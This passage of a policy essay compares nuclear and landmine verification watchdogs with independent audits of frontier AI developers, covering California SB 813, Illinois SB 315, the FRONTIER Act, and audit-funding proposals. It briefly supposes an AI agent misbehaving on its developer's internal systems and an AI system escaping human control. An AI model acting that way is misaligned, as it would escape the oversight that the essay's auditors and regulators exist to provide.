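Such a database would take little staff time, as IAEA analysts spend at most about an hour a day on theirs. But the IAEA compares its open sources with states' declarations and its own inspectors' findings. A private AI database would have no inspection findings, and many of its entries would be the companies' own announcements. It would help watchdogs notice when a company contradicts itself, but would reveal much less about what the company has never mentioned.

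### Looking for what cannot be hidden

This lesson carries over well to computing capacity. An AI company cannot hide a large data centre's cooling equipment, just as Iran could not hide the excavation at Natanz. Watchdogs can also test released models, an option nuclear analysts never had.

Outside monitoring carries over poorly to models that a company uses only internally. The rockets used in the Ghouta chemical attack left wreckage that local activists could photograph, but if an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's own computers, the main evidence is in logs that the developer controls. Outsiders can monitor the scale of AI development and the abilities of released products without permission, but to monitor internal use they need a whistleblower or access to records.

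### Checkable evidence and a record that can be scored

Publishing evidence ought to be easier in AI than in most weapons cases, because a tester can publish questions and code for others to run the next day. But a company can train its next model on published questions, some tests would help a criminal build a weapon, and a company may change or withdraw a model before anyone repeats the tests on it.

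When evidence from inside a company cannot be published, having a second qualified reader check it may be the best available substitute. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evaluator give its full report to both the company and an oversight body, while the public receives a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, what it found and what it could not examine. If the company disputed a finding, a panel of other evaluators would review it. This resembles the role of the British laboratory that tested the soil from Birjinni. The arrangement would have clearly improved on METR's heavily redacted November report, though outside scientists would still be unable to check the evidence themselves.

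A watchdog can also build a track record faster in AI. The analysts who estimated the American nuclear stockpile waited decades for official figures, but readers could check Epoch AI's estimates against SpaceX's filing within months. Claims about what a model can do are easy to check too, once people have used it.

Claims about catastrophic risk are much harder to score. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 models a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and none of them does. The chance of seeing no catastrophes would be about 82 percent if the estimates were right, and still about 36 percent if the true risk were 5 percent for each model. Twenty safe releases would therefore be weak evidence that the evaluator was right, and waiting for a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to find out. Evaluators can instead make narrower predictions, such as whether a model will complete a certain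 attack by a certain date, and let others score them.

The methods are also unsettled. Kalkar and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators expect companies to compare their computer simulations of reactor accidents with experimental data. No comparable data exist for an AI system escaping human control. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a formal result, so that a company cannot pass an evaluation by withholding information. Apollo Research did something similar when it declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

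### A written standard for something that keeps changing

The Mine Ban Treaty sets deadlines, so Landmine Monitor can report that Greece missed one. AI needs standards like this at least as much, because without them a watchdog has to argue about what a company should have done as well as what it did. Company safety frameworks are only a start, because each company can revise its own.

The pace of AI development is another problem. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading AI companies at about two months, so an annual audit could cover six models. They would limit each finding to one version of a system in one use, and require a new review when the version changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest a more practical approach, in which auditors would review slow-moving matters such as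 governance periodically, start a new review after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest changes automatically.

The lesson therefore holds, but a standard for AI should specify when a finding expires. A treaty's definition of a landmine from 1997 could still apply in 2026, whereas a test that a model failed in January may be little evidence about the version on sale in March.

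### Allies with power and a company that can sue

An AI watchdog can look for allies among legislators, prosecutors and regulators, much as the nuclear groups did. But it has no inspectorate like the IAEA, which can act on outside tips. A company it criticises may also sue or subpoena it, which Soviet officials could not have done to NRDC in an American court.

Legislators have considered this risk mainly for official auditors. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a federal proposal of June 2026 that would have protected licensed verifiers from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. That protection would not have covered an unlicensed blogger who published an unwelcome test. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith researchers as well as for auditors. Without one, the lesson about allies matters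 even more in AI than it did for weapons, because a small group may need a powerful ally just to keep working.

### From goodwill to a legal right

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for independent audits of frontier AI in January 2026. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second uses more private information and relies less on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Weapons inspectors have to assume that the host may be cheating, but only at the fourth level could an AI auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

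The plan is not binding. Several of its many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or other groups that could benefit from more demand for audits, although this does not make the proposed safeguards less sensible. The plan also includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

California went part of the way with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for this status and procedures for suspending an IVO that has a conflict of interest or misrepresents its findings. It also states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The main incentive to do so is that if someone sues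 over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the recognised standards, though the audit does not settle the case.

Illinois's SB 315 is stronger. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

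So an auditor in Illinois will have a right to see evidence that METR could only request from Anthropic. But the company still writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether it followed the law's requirements for that framework. The highest penalty, $3 million for a repeated violation, is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's revenue in the qualifying year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a watchdog that found a breach would have to persuade the attorney general to act, as Landmine Monitor has to persuade a government. The law does bar companies from retaliating against covered employees who report catastrophic risks, which gives insiders some of the protection that Joseph Rotblat wanted for people who reported treaty violations.

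The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would go further. It would require large developers to have annual audits, and the very largest to also hire a federally licensed IVO (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The IVO would judge whether the company had kept its promises and whether its precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a great deal to the IVO's judgement. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one.

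That would give evaluators a powerful ally, which most watchdogs have lacked. But the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, notes that each company would choose its own IVO. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers, and its sponsors name Illinois's law as a target. The bill and the Illinois law would cover different companies. For example, a company that had trained a large enough model, earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

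The bill is not close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its introduction and referral to House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills that had left committee by 17 September had reached the House floor. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER Act as only introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

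| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Start | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit plan by Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | None | No date | Everything |
| California SB 813 | Law | The state sets criteria for IVOs | By 1 January 2028 | Whether a company uses an IVO |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual audits of large developers | 1 January 2028 | The choice of auditor and much of the safety framework |
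| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Annual audits, plus licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Only after it passes | The choice of auditor or IVO |
| Pooled fund by Kalkar and colleagues | Proposal | None until a law compels companies to pay | No date | Everything, for now |

Baker's history gives some reason to accept weak laws at first, because every strong system of nuclear verification grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. It would still be better for legislators to strengthen AI laws before there is an AI equivalent of the Iraqi failure. The Illinois law may not survive in its present form. Its audit requirement makes it more exposed to a federal challenge than similar state laws, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

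### Separating who pays from who chooses

Weapons watchdogs could rely on donations because they were small and chose their own projects. Regular audits of every large AI company will cost more and have to continue when donors lose interest, so the companies will probably have to pay. That raises the question of whether they should also choose the auditor.

Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one could go to another. This gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. None of the three American measures in the table removes this incentive. California allows the assessed company to pay its IVO at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Illinois requires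 auditors to be financially independent of frontier companies, but the companies still hire them.

The alternative that Kalkar and colleagues propose is a compulsory fund:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees in advance, according to how much evaluation their systems need.
2. Evaluators bid for each job with a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they will need.
3. A separate administrator picks the evaluator, looking at competence and conflicts of interest before cost. The company can object to a conflict but cannot choose a replacement.
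4. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

Some industries already help pay for their own oversight. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have helped fund the government's review of their products since 1992. Voluntary funds are less secure. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta funds the board through a trust that the company cannot revoke, but the board still needs Meta to add money.

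A compulsory fund would be the best protection against companies shopping for lenient auditors. It would also make the administrator a target for lobbying, and a poor choice there could affect every evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would have a public body approve the budget and fees, and would keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's management. Even if this worked, the evaluators would mostly answer questions assigned to them. Groups that choose their own questions, as Eliot Higgins did when he measured a rocket and Epoch did when it counted chillers in Memphis, would still need donors.

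### Whether the laws watch the wrong thing

Kalkar and colleagues think the new laws focus too much on frontier models and catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A flawed hiring system could wrongly reject a million applicants without meeting that definition. A model that is harmless when drafting emails might also cause harm when screening job applications, so testing the model alone could miss the problem.

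Kalkar and colleagues add that organisations using AI often cannot get the evidence they need. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for the data, the agency could not provide credible, complete and timely answers. The researchers would therefore require developers to share information with evaluators who examine how other organisations use the developers' products.

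Kalkar and colleagues are right that a system built around frontier companies will tend to answer those companies' questions. They also have a stake in the debate, since two of them run a project that tests AI in everyday use. The best argument for focusing on frontier companies is that catastrophes may be irreversible and qualified evaluators are scarce. Existing regulators can also deal with some everyday harms, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses of AI need no independent evaluation.

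The weapons cases support having watchdogs specialise. NRDC's seismologists did not investigate chemical attacks, and Landmine Monitor does not count warheads. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise approve each evaluator only for particular kinds of work, so a group qualified to test AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess cyberattacks. California's law allows for such specialisation because it covers AI systems in general, whereas Illinois requires audits only of the largest frontier developers.
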